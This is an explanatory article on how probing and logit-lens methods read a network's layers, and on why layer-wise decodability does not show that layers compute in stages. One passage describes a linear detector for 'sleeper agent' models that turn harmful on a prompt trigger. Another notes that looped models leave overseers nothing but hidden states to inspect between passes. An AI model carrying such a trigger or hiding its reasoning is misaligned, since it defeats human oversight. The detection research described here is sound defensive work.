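# What stage-by-stage probing of neural networks assumes about how they compute

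## Layers, probes and vocabulary lenses

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of computations called layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. In layer-by-layer decoding, researchers study this process by recording each layer's numbers and trying to recover information from them, such as a word's part of speech or the next word the network will produce.

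The stage-by-stage reading is the inference, from what can be decoded at each layer, that the layers carry out distinct steps in order. For example, if grammatical information becomes recoverable at layer 5 and the answer to a question at layer 30, then on this reading the network handles the grammar first and the answer later. That may well be true of a given network, but the decoding results alone don't establish it, and the inference seems least secure in networks that run the same layers several times.

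### Layers and the residual stream

Most of this work now concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, is a convenient example because it has few parts. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) describes the largest version. A table turns each input token into a vector of 1,600 numbers, each of 48 successive layers takes in a vector of that size and returns another, and a last matrix turns the final vector into 50,257 scores.

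A hidden state is the network's vector at one layer and one token position. This GPT-2 produces 480 hidden states for a ten-token sentence.

A transformer layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions. Each position produces a "query" vector, a "key" vector and a "value" vector. The better a position's query matches another position's key, the more of that position's value flows into it. In a language model like GPT-2, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After "The keys to the cabinet", attention lets the state at "cabinet" take in the plural "keys", so that the model can predict "are" and not "is". The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix.

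Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the two additions separately; folded into one line they become

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the hidden state after l layers, and F_l is everything that the next layer computes from it, attention and MLP together. (Strictly, h_l stands for the states at all positions at once, since attention works across them. The formula also leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step.) Starting from the input vector h_0 and applying the rule L times gives

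h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

Researchers call this running sum, at a given token position, the residual stream. Whatever layer 3 adds is still part of the sum at layer 8, unless a layer in between has added something that cancels it. The equation is the same whether each layer adds a new quantity that the next one needs or successive layers keep correcting an estimate of the same quantity (known as iterative refinement).

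### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict a chosen property, leaving the network itself unchanged. Take parts of speech. The researcher runs GPT-2 over sentences in which people have already marked every word as a noun, a verb and so on. She stores the hidden state at layer 8 for each word along with its label, and fits

ŷ = softmax(W h_8 + b)

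where ŷ is a list of probabilities, one per label, and softmax is the function that turns raw scores into probabilities summing to one. Training adjusts only W and b, to reduce the prediction error on the labelled examples. With twelve labels that makes 19,212 adjustable numbers, against about 1.5 billion in GPT-2. The usual score is the share of correct answers on examples that the researcher held back from training. A new probe at every layer yields a curve of accuracy against depth, and curves of this sort are a large part of the evidence for stage-by-stage readings.

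This probe is linear, meaning that each label's score is a weighted sum of the 1,600 numbers. Barez and colleagues advise keeping probes about that simple where possible. A probe with layers of its own may succeed where a linear one fails, but then it is hard to tell whether the numbers already encoded the property nonlinearly or the probe computed it.

Accuracy also needs a baseline, because a probe can learn arbitrary patterns. In a control task, the researcher keeps the hidden states, assigns the labels at random, and trains the probe again. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. A probe with 95% accuracy on the real labels and 90% on random ones would have a selectivity of five points, and its high accuracy would be poor evidence that the hidden states encode parts of speech. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, because the information may be missing or the probe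 may be too weak to extract it.

### How the logit lens works

Somebody has to choose the labels before training a probe. Teaching material from the Bau Lab, a research group that studies the internals of AI models, gives this as a reason to look for ways of reading hidden states without an external classifier. The logit lens is the simplest of them, and it borrows a decoder that the model already has. In its last step a language model normalises the final hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, which gives one score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary. The lens applies the same step to an earlier hidden state:

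p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

Computing p_l requires no training. At the last layer, p_l is the model's output. At layer 20 of GPT-2, it is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining 28 layers.

nostalgebraist tried the lens on a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. At one point the text runs "We train GPT-3, an aut", and the token that comes next is "oregressive", completing "autoregressive". At intermediate layers the top-ranked token was "oreceptor". That makes "autoreceptor", a real word (it belongs to neuroscience) and a fair continuation of the letters, but out of place in a paper on language models. Later layers settled on "oregressive". A little further on, after "model with 175", the top token was at first "million", and the model ended up predicting a comma. The right answer was "billion". The lens therefore follows the model towards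 its own output, whether or not that output is correct.

The list of top tokens in the "aut" example fits two descriptions. The model may work in two stages, with one layer completing the spelling and a later layer taking account of the topic, or it may make a single guess that improves as more context reaches it.

The layer at which an answer "appears" also depends on how highly the researcher requires it to rank. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where the natural next token is C. Under the lens, C may enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 but reach first place only at layer 12. A researcher who counts the top twenty would therefore place the answer six layers earlier than one who counts only the top token.

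The method also assumes that the output matrix can decode intermediate states. A later variant, the tuned lens, relaxes this assumption by learning a correction for each layer. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method shows only some of what is in the hidden state.

### Feedforward, recurrent and looped networks

GPT-2 is a feedforward network. Each layer has its own weights and runs once on the way from input to output, and no hidden state returns to an earlier layer. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, each time to a result of the previous step.

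The repetition can run along two different directions, as Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, explains. The recurrent networks that were common before transformers repeat over tokens. Such a network reads a text one token at a time and carries a state forward:

s_t = G(s_(t−1), x_t)

A new token x_t enters at every step, so the number of steps is the length of the text. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, repeats over depth. It takes the hidden states for the tokens it already has and sends them through the same block of layers several times before it outputs anything:

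h_(r+1) = B(h_r)

Here r counts the passes and B is the whole block, attention included, so positions still exchange information on every pass.

Ordinary language models have a kind of feedback, since each token they generate becomes part of the input for the next one. "Reasoning" models use this to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The feedback in these models is text, which a person can read, whereas a looped model feeds back a hidden state.

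A loop that runs a fixed number of times can be redrawn as a feedforward network. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a language model whose weights became publicly available in July 2026, has 22 layers and runs them twice. Draw the second pass above the first and the result is a stack of 44 layers with no cycle in it, in which the 23rd layer has the weights of the 1st, the 24th those of the 2nd, and so on up to the 44th, which has those of the 22nd. Each of these 44 executions is a virtual layer. In the notation used above,

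h_(l+1) = h_l + F_(l mod 22)(h_l), for l = 0, 1, …, 43

where l mod 22 is the remainder when l is divided by 22. The subscript on F is the only thing that separates this from an ordinary 44-layer transformer. The two drawings describe the same arithmetic and give the same output. Raschka points out that the loop saves the memory that a second set of weights would take up but hardly any computation, because the model still has to carry out all 44 executions.

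Other looped models unroll in the same way:

| Model | Layers and passes | Executions when unrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 layers, run twice | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B (ByteDance) | 48 layers, run four times | 192 |
| A 3.5-billion-parameter recurrent-depth model of 2025 | 2 initial layers, 4 looped layers, 2 final layers; the user sets the number of passes | 132 at 32 passes |

At the start of every pass, the 2025 model's looped layers receive the output of the initial layers again, along with the result of the previous pass. This is called input injection, and it adds some arrows to the drawing of the unrolled stack. Some other designs let the number of passes vary from token to token, so their unrolled stack has no single height. For any one input, though, the stack is finite and can be drawn once the passes have run.

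After unrolling, a researcher can train 44 probes on Nanbeige, one per virtual layer, or apply the logit lens 44 times. The resulting curves may look just like those from an ordinary transformer, but they support fewer conclusions. Virtual layers 1 and 23 share the same weights and therefore apply the same function. If a probe finds one property after layer 1 and another after layer 23, the difference must come from the states those layers received. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so different layers can learn different jobs, though they may not.

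### Two claims about layer 8

The question for the whole subject is how to get from the first of these claims to the second:

- Property X is decodable at layer 8.
- Layer 8 computes X and hands it to layer 9.

The first claim is that recorded hidden states are statistically related to labels. A simple probe with high selectivity and high accuracy on held-out examples is good evidence for it. The second claim is causal, and requires that layer 8 itself added X to the residual stream and that layer 9 uses it.

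The first claim can be true when the second is false. Layer 3 may have added X, and the residual stream may only be carrying it past layer 8. X may also be present but unused, since Barez and colleagues note that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. The probe may instead have detected something correlated with X. If X is a word's part of speech, for example, the probe may have detected how common the word is. In a network that works by iterative refinement, layer 8 may only be where a steadily improving estimate of X became accurate enough for the probe to detect.

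In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) sort methods for studying networks into those that observe and those that intervene. Probes and the logit lens, as described here, only observe. Testing the second claim requires an intervention. A common one is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the state from another run and checks whether the output changes accordingly. This settles only part of the claim. If the output follows the transplanted layer-8 state, something in that state matters to the layers above. Finding out whether layer 8 produced it or received it from below requires intervening on the layer's own addition, F_7(h_7).

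The weaker claim is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a harmful behaviour. The detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. Such a detector can work without anyone knowing which layer computes what, but explaining how the model reaches its answer requires that knowledge.

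The difference between the two claims has come to matter in practice in 2026. Developers now openly release looped language models, including Nanbeige and Ouro. Following an earlier report by The Information, Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping in part of its architecture, though Raschka found no official confirmation of the design. A looped model produces no text between one pass of the loop and the next, so anyone who wants to know what it is doing at that point has to work from its hidden states.

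## What a layer-by-layer reading assumes

Saying that a network works in stages implies that its layers are in some way independent of one another. Papers that infer stages from layers rarely specify the kind of independence, and there are at least three possibilities.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Layers may be independent in the sense that each state depends on earlier states only through the one just before it. The network computes h_9 from h_8 alone, so layer 3 can affect h_9 only through h_8. This is the Markov property. An ordinary transformer has it if h_8 includes the states at all token positions. The state at a single position isn't enough, because attention brings in information from other positions. A looped model with input injection has the property only if the injected input counts as part of the state.

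Layers may also be independent in having their own weights. The 48 layers of GPT-2 do, while Nanbeige's 44 virtual layers share 22 sets.

The strongest form of a layer-by-layer reading assumes that each layer does a separable job. If layer 5 works out the grammar, for example, a researcher could describe or replace that step without redescribing the rest of the network.

Neither of the weaker properties guarantees separable jobs. Several layers with different weights can learn much the same function. Shared weights also don't rule out separate jobs. If the hidden state includes a count of the passes so far, a looped block can parse a sentence on the first pass and look up a fact on the second, much as a program repeats the same instructions and branches on a variable.

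A decodability claim requires none of this. It would be just as true if the recorded vectors came from a loop or from complicated feedback connections. A logit-lens reading, taken literally, requires none of it either. A stage-by-stage reading does require separable jobs, since that is the claim itself. It also requires the Markov property, because otherwise a later step could draw on something other than the recorded state. It doesn't strictly require separate weights, although sharing weights removes one reason to expect separate jobs.

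Three more assumptions come in with the methods. The table puts them beside the senses of independence.

| Assumption | Does "X is decodable at layer 8" require it? | Does a stage-by-stage reading require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The next state depends only on the current one | No | Yes |
| Each layer has its own weights | No | No, but it makes the reading more plausible |
| Each layer does a separable job | No | Yes |
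| All layers use the same coordinate system | No | Yes, if the evidence comes from the logit lens |
| The computation happens at the position being read | No | Yes |
| Later layers use what is decodable | No | Yes |

### Two mechanisms with the same readings

Even in a very small network, it is hard to show by observation that the steps do separable jobs. Suppose the network's state is a single number, the input is 0, and a researcher records 4, 6 and 7 after three successive steps.

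A loop could produce these readings. On every pass it halves the distance between the current number and 8:

x → x + (8 − x)/2

This is iterative refinement, and 8 is the loop's fixed point, the state that another pass would leave unchanged. Three distinct layers could produce the same readings by adding 4, then 2, then 1, regardless of their input. A better probe would not help the researcher tell the loop from the three layers, because the readings are already exact.

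Now she intervenes and starts both networks at 2.

| Network | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop that halves the gap to 8 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Layers that add 4, 2 and 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Loop that halves the gap to 8 | 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.25 |
| Layers that add 4, 2 and 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The loop absorbed most of the change, while the three layers passed it on in full. The original readings could not reveal this because they measure only how much each step added in one situation, not how much it would have added in another.

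Real recordings cover many inputs. If 2 had been among the ordinary inputs, the researcher could have told the two networks apart just by watching. But an accuracy curve averages over inputs, and the average can hide a difference like this. Some informative states may also never arise from an ordinary input, and then only an intervention can produce them.

Three layers with separate weights would also end at 7.25 if each had learned to halve the gap. So although the intervention distinguishes refinement from fixed additions, it cannot show whether the steps share weights.

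### Information does not grow with depth

The Markov property has a consequence that seems at first to forbid rising probe curves. The mutual information I(Y; H) is the number of bits by which knowing H reduces uncertainty about Y, for an observer with unlimited computing power. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, explain their method by way of a theorem about this quantity, the data processing inequality. Let Y be some property of the input and H_l the states at all positions after l layers. Then

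I(Y; H_(l+1)) ≤ I(Y; H_l)

So no layer can add information about the input. Whether a photograph contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and any part of that bit in the hidden states was already in the pixels. (In a loop with input injection, H_l has to include the injected input, because otherwise a later pass could recover something that an earlier one had lost.) Yet the linear probes that Alain and Bengio trained on image classifiers almost always got better with depth.

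Part of the explanation can be that a probe often reads only one position, where mutual information can rise from layer to layer. In "The keys to the cabinet", the vector at "cabinet" initially contains no information about "keys". Attention then adds the information that "keys" is plural, which was already in the network at another position.

The states at all positions together don't show even this much movement. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) considered BERT, a Google language model that predates today's assistants. If BERT produces a different set of states for every sentence, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its states. The inequality then becomes an equality, and the states hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that searching hidden states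 for syntax may not be well founded, at least if the aim is to measure information.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves, for decoder-only transformers (the GPT type), the assumption that different prompts produce different states. The conditions are mild: the activation function must be real-analytic, a technical form of smoothness, the initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of finitely many gradient steps of size below one. Then, with probability one, no two prompts produce the same final state at the last token. The states at any earlier layer determine that final state, so no two prompts can share all their states at an earlier layer either. One can build exceptions by hand, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same input vector.

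The proof applies to exact real numbers, but computers round numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs. They found no two alike in any model or layer they tested. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for treating two states as the same.

If a model's full hidden state preserves all the information in the prompt at every layer, then its mutual information with any property of the prompt is the same at every layer. This measure therefore can't be used to put processing steps in order. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a failed probe of such a model also never shows that the information is gone.

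Recovering the information can take a lot of computation, though. Their recovery algorithm goes through the prompt one token at a time. At each position, it runs the model on candidate tokens from the vocabulary and keeps the one whose hidden state matches the recorded state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also describes the remaining problem as computing the one correct answer efficiently.

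### Usable information

If the amount of information stays constant, a probe curve must be measuring how easily an observer with limited computing power can extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their motivating example is an encrypted message, which tells an observer with unlimited computing power as much about its topic as the plain text does, but tells any other observer less.

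Let V be the set of predictors that the observer may use, for example all logistic classifiers. The uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing a state h is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach:

H_V(Y | h) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[h](y)

where f[h](y) is the probability that f assigns to the true label. (Strictly it is an infimum, since a predictor may only approach the lowest value.) Usable information is the improvement over having no state to look at:

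I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | h)

This quantity equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function. When V is restricted, it can be smaller, and it can increase when a layer rearranges its input.

XOR shows the difference at its starkest. Let a and b be two independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The state (a, b) settles Y completely, so it holds 1 bit about it. A logistic probe computes

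p(Y = 1) = σ(w_1·a + w_2·b + k)

where σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. Start with all three parameters at zero, so that the probe answers 50% every time. Raising w_1 brings the probe closer to the truth when a = 1 and b = 0, and takes it equally far from the truth when both are 1. The same cancellation holds for w_2 and k. The loss is convex, which means that if no small change helps, no large one does. The best logistic probe therefore answers 50% in all four cases, and its usable information is zero.

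Next, let an MLP append a third number to the state:

a + b − 2·max(0, a + b − 1)

This value is 0 when the bits match and 1 when they differ, so it equals Y. A logistic probe can get arbitrarily close to perfect predictions by putting a large enough weight on it. Usable information therefore rises from 0 bits to 1, while mutual information stays at 1 bit.

(Accuracy would give a slightly different impression. A linear rule that answers "differ" unless both bits are 0 gets three of the four cases right, although it earns nothing when scored in bits.)

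The example also involves attention if a starts at token position 1 and b at position 2. Attention copies a to position 2, where the MLP outputs the XOR of a and b.

| State | Mutual information with Y, both positions | Mutual information with Y, position 2 only | Usable by a logistic probe at position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| After attention | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| After the MLP | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

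The logistic probe finds Y only after the MLP, and a stage-by-stage reading would be right here because the MLP did compute the XOR. But a probe with a small hidden layer of its own would already succeed after attention. Changing V moves the "stage" at which the XOR appears, even though the network is the same.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, showed that ordinary probing estimates usable information, with the probe's design as V. Pimentel and colleagues had recommended always using the strongest probe available because it gives the best estimate of mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues' answer is that probing should target usable information instead.

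Even a strong probe measures only the information it has learned to extract. When Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much BERT's states reveal about parts of speech in Turkish, they got 0.13 bits less than from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The true mutual information can't be lower for BERT, because BERT's state determines the word, and the word determines its fastText vector. They attributed the gap to limited training data and called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

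The choice of baseline can also change the shape of a curve. Part-of-speech information seems to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Hewitt and colleagues gave the probe the original word vector alongside the hidden state, so that its score reflected only what the word vector alone didn't reveal. By this measure, the information lasted much deeper into the network. The part that faded had come from the input layer. The same correction didn't change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

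Xu and colleagues say that usable information violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and usable information is a different quantity. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to training data. They distinguish between the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract and the part that looks random to it, and argue that deterministic computation can increase both.

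### The position being read, and whether anything uses it

Suppose a later layer in the two-bit network uses attention to copy the finished XOR from position 2 to position 3. The accuracy of a probe at position 3 would jump from chance to perfect at that layer, even though the layer only copied the XOR. A researcher who probed only position 3 would wrongly conclude that this layer computed it.

Something similar seems to happen in vision transformers that count objects. Such a model divides an image into patches, gives each a position, and adds one more position, the CLS token, from which it takes its answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on probes for the count at both kinds of position. In the early layers, replacing the states of patches that contained objects changed the prediction, even though probes on those patches did poorly. The probes passed 90% accuracy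 only in the final layers, where replacing the states no longer changed the prediction. A plausible explanation is that attention had already carried the count to the CLS token, so the network no longer used the patches when the count was easiest to read from them.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) probes for judgments such as whether a person acted intentionally, both at the last token of the prompt and where the model gives its verdict. The curves for the two positions often had similar shapes, rising from the early layers to a peak in the middle or later ones. The paper notes that this similarity doesn't imply that the model performs the same computation at both positions.

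The layer where a property is easiest to decode can also be far from the layer where the network starts to use it. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a conversation partner's expertise was most decodable at layer 8 but began to affect the model's behaviour only near layer 36. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a different pattern in Chameleon-7B, where decodability was uniform across layers but causal influence was concentrated in a few.

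### What the logit lens leaves out

Probing can work even when layers store the same property in different ways, because the researcher trains a new probe for each layer. The logit lens uses the same output matrix at every layer, so it depends on the layers sharing a coordinate system.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make the dependence explicit. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, one can write the model's final scores in terms of any earlier state h_l:

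scores = W_U · norm(h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_(l+1)(h_(l+1)) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1)))

Set every F in this expression to zero, and what remains, W_U · norm(h_l), is the logit lens.

Zero is a somewhat arbitrary stand-in for the missing updates, as Belrose and colleagues observe. If the later layers add roughly the same vector on every input, that vector works as a constant which the output matrix expects to find, and leaving it out presents the matrix with a kind of state it never met in training. (They also measured a systematic bias towards some vocabulary items.)

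The layers that add 4, 2 and 1 are a small example of this. After the first layer, a lens that reads off the current number gives 4, although the output will be 7. The remaining layers always add 3, so the output is already fixed, even though the lens's reading can make it look unsettled.

Belrose and colleagues correct for this with a learned constant b_l. They also add a learned matrix A_l, because the coordinates themselves drift: the further apart two layers are, the less alike the statistics of their hidden states. Together these make the tuned lens:

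tuned lens scores = W_U · norm(A_l·h_l + b_l)

The correction makes it harder to tell which stage of the computation a network has reached. In the toy networks, a tuned lens after the first step could be exactly right. For the three layers, it would add 3 to the current number x. For the loop, it would compute 6 + x/4, which turns 4 into 7 and 5 into 7.25. Both formulas give the final output two steps early because they do the arithmetic of those two steps themselves. An accurate tuned-lens reading at layer 8 therefore means that a simple map can predict the output from there, though the network may still have to compute that output in later layers.

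The plain logit lens gives weaker evidence when it misses the answer than when it finds it. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, notes that a correct reading locates the answer along a direction that the output matrix can decode, but a poor reading doesn't show that the answer is undecodable at that layer. The answer may be encoded there in other coordinates. If a later layer then moves it into the output matrix's coordinates, it will seem to appear suddenly, and a researcher may mistake this change of format for the point at which the model works out the answer.

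### Does addition make the residual stream linear?

People often defend the lens by arguing that layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream is linear, and it makes sense to read a middle state with the tools meant for the last one. John Hewitt, who also led the work on conditional probing, disputes this argument in an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*.

He grants that a late state is a sum of everything the earlier layers added, each with weight one, and so is linear in those contributions. But the contributions depend on one another. Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to the state at layer 8. Layers 9 to 20 then receive different inputs, so their own additions, which are most of the terms in the sum, change too. The MLPs respond nonlinearly, normalisation rescales everything by the size of the whole vector, and attention at later positions can pick up the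 altered state. As a result, the change in the state at layer 20 is generally not v or a simple function of v.

Both toy networks keep a running sum, but they respond differently to the same change. Adding 2 at the start changes the output of the three layers by 2 and the output of the loop by 0.25. The loop is a simple case because it shrinks every change by the same factor of eight. In a real transformer, the factor would vary with the state and the direction of the change.

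Hewitt points out that the supposed linearity does not depend on residual connections. In a network without them, each state is also a weighted sum of all earlier contributions, with weight one on the latest and zero on the rest, so by that standard every neural network is linear. He also rejects the weaker claim that each layer reads from the stream linearly. An MLP begins with a matrix multiplication, but a nonlinear function follows, and the MLP as a whole can approximate very complicated functions.

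He concludes that nothing in the architecture guarantees that the lens, applied at a middle layer, correctly shows the word the model is "going to say". That would require the computation from the middle layers to the last one to be linear, but the architecture guarantees only that the model's scores are linear in the final normalised state.

The argument succeeds against the defence it targets, but linearity is not quite the right requirement. The lens's reliability depends on how the later updates affect the scores, which has to be measured. Later layers that only rotated the state would be linear but would still turn the lens's output into nonsense. If the later updates are nonlinear but small, or mostly strengthen the scores that are already highest, the lens will rank the tokens much as the final layer does.

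The comparison with networks that lack residual connections also ignores what happens when a layer outputs zero. A residual layer then passes on its input unchanged and in the same coordinates, while a layer without a residual connection passes on only zeros. Residual networks therefore start with a bias towards keeping their coordinates. Hewitt allows for something close to this when he suggests that residual connections probably make it easier for training to find functions in which additive changes carry through. He treats this as a hypothesis that still needs to be supported by results.

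The lens shows what the model would output if its remaining layers were skipped. Calling that output the model's current guess requires evidence from the particular model, such as lens readings that closely match the final output, or edits to the hidden state that change the readings and the final output in the same way. Treating a series of these guesses as steps also requires that the layers do separable jobs, which would remain unproven even if the residual stream were perfectly linear.

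## Classifier probes and the claim of an ordered pipeline

In 2016, Alain and Bengio compared linear probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many points at once. They studied image classifiers, and their probes had the same task as the networks, which was to classify the image.

Alain and Bengio's clearest results are for ResNet-50, a residual network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It has 16 blocks, each of which adds its output to a running state, much as a transformer layer does. After every block, they pooled the features over the height and width of the image, leaving one number per channel, and fitted a linear classifier to those numbers. The table gives the probes' error rates on held-out images at selected points.

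| Point in ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| Block 3 | 256 | 88% |
| Block 4 | 512 | 87% |
| Block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The deeper probes had more input features, so the comparison slightly favors them. But this can't fully explain their lower error, because the error still drops by 26 points from block 8 to block 13, where the number of channels stays the same.

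Alain and Bengio wondered whether the layers of such a network keep refining the same representation or change it more fundamentally at some point. They pointed to the three places where the network shrinks the image and adds channels. The error falls by one point at the first, rises by one point at the second and falls by ten at the third, so the curve has no consistent break at these places. A steady decline fits iterative refinement, but separate steps could also produce it, as with the toy networks.

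Alain and Bengio claimed less than later readers of probe curves often do. They described the rise in linear separability from layer to layer as a by-product of training, since the training objective applies directly only to the last layer, and they did not know why the rise was so regular. Layers can help a probe without any training. In a small digit classifier with random weights, they cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

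### Eight tasks in BERT

Probing for a single label yields one curve, so finding an order of steps requires probing for several labels. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, took their labels from the steps of traditional language software. Such a program tags parts of speech, parses the sentence, finds named entities, works out semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally decides which phrases refer to the same thing (coreference). Tenney and colleagues asked whether these steps appear in the same order in BERT's layers.

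Their method, edge probing, turns every task into labelling a stretch of words or a pair of stretches. In "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", the entity probe has to label "Pierre Vinken" as a person. The semantic-role probe receives "join" and "Pierre Vinken" and has to label the second as the one who does the joining. All eight tasks use the same design of classifier. (Parsing counts as two tasks, constituents and dependencies. The remaining two tasks are relations between entities and "proto-roles", which are finer properties of a verb's participants.)

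They placed each task in the network in two ways. In the first, the probe receives a weighted mix of all layers,

mix = γ · (s_0·h_0 + s_1·h_1 + … + s_L·h_L)

where the weights s_l are positive, sum to one, and adjust during training along with the probe. The average layer number under these weights is the task's centre of gravity:

centre of gravity = 0·s_0 + 1·s_1 + … + L·s_L

The second way is cumulative scoring. The researcher trains a series of probes, in which the first sees only layer 0 (the word vectors), the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on. The gain from layer l is

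Δ_l = score with layers 0 to l − score with layers 0 to l−1

and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by gain:

expected layer = (1·Δ_1 + 2·Δ_2 + … + L·Δ_L) / (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_L)

If a probe improves by 6 points at layer 1, 3 points at layer 2 and 1 point at layer 6, its expected layer is (6 + 6 + 6)/10, or 1.8.

Tenney and colleagues examined a 12-layer and a 24-layer BERT and reported that the tasks follow the traditional order of parts of speech, parsing, entities, semantic roles, and coreference. Many researchers took this as evidence that BERT processes language in stages.

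### The order depends on the measure

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, checked how closely each measure follows the traditional order of the eight tasks. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer and 0.319 for the centre of gravity. With only eight tasks, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.319 about 44% of the time, so the evidence for the pipeline comes almost entirely from the expected layer.

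Gains and mixing weights can disagree. A layer produces a gain when adding it improves the probe beyond what it achieved with all the earlier layers. A mixing weight reflects how much the probe relies on a layer when every layer is available. If layer 4 makes a property easy to extract and layers 5 to 15 preserve it, the gain comes at layer 4, but the probe may spread its weights over layers 4 to 15.

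The expected layer also has a weakness, because it is an average and can fall far from the layers where most of the improvement happens. Two invented tasks in a 24-layer network illustrate this.

| | Gain at layer 1 | Later gains | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 9 points | 3 points at layer 2 | 1.25 |
| Task B | 6 points | half a point at each of layers 2 to 24 | 8.9 |

Both tasks improve most at layer 1. Task B looks like a middle-layer task only because its remaining gains are small and spread across the whole network. If all its gains had been equal, its expected layer would have been 12.5, even though no layer would have had a special role in the task.

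Niu and colleagues found something close to this in BERT. The gains peaked in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them. Tasks later in the pipeline had gains spread more evenly across the layers (pipeline position and unevenness had a correlation of −0.869). They concluded that the three most semantic tasks have no particular location. In their view, the data are equally consistent with BERT holding surface, syntactic and semantic information side by side in all its layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

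This seems right as an objection to locating coreference at a particular layer. But a weaker ordering still holds, because part-of-speech probes stop improving early, while more semantic probes keep improving into later layers.

The gains are also noisier than the formula implies. Each probe can use everything the previous one could, so a gain should never be negative, yet many were. Tenney and colleagues suggested that a new layer can add distracting features that cause the probe to overfit. If so, the gains depend both on the information a layer adds and on how well the probe generalises.

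Another well-known set of results, by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, is the source of the slogan that BERT has surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. They probed each layer of a 12-layer BERT separately on ten tasks. Niu and colleagues list the best layer for each:

| Kind of task | Best layer |
|---|---|
| Surface | sentence length 3, which word occurs 4 |
| Syntactic | tree depth 6, top constituents 7, swapped neighbouring words 9 |
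| Semantic | subject number 6, object number 7, tense 9, swapped clauses 9, a word out of place 12 |

The surface tasks come first, but the syntactic and semantic tasks mostly share the same layers. Without the surface tasks, the rank correlation with the supposed order falls from 0.596 to 0.269. The best layer is also uncertain for some tasks. The scores for tense at layers 6 and 11 differ by only 0.3 percentage points, so a slightly different probe could have moved that task from the middle of the network to the top.

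### What the probe contributes

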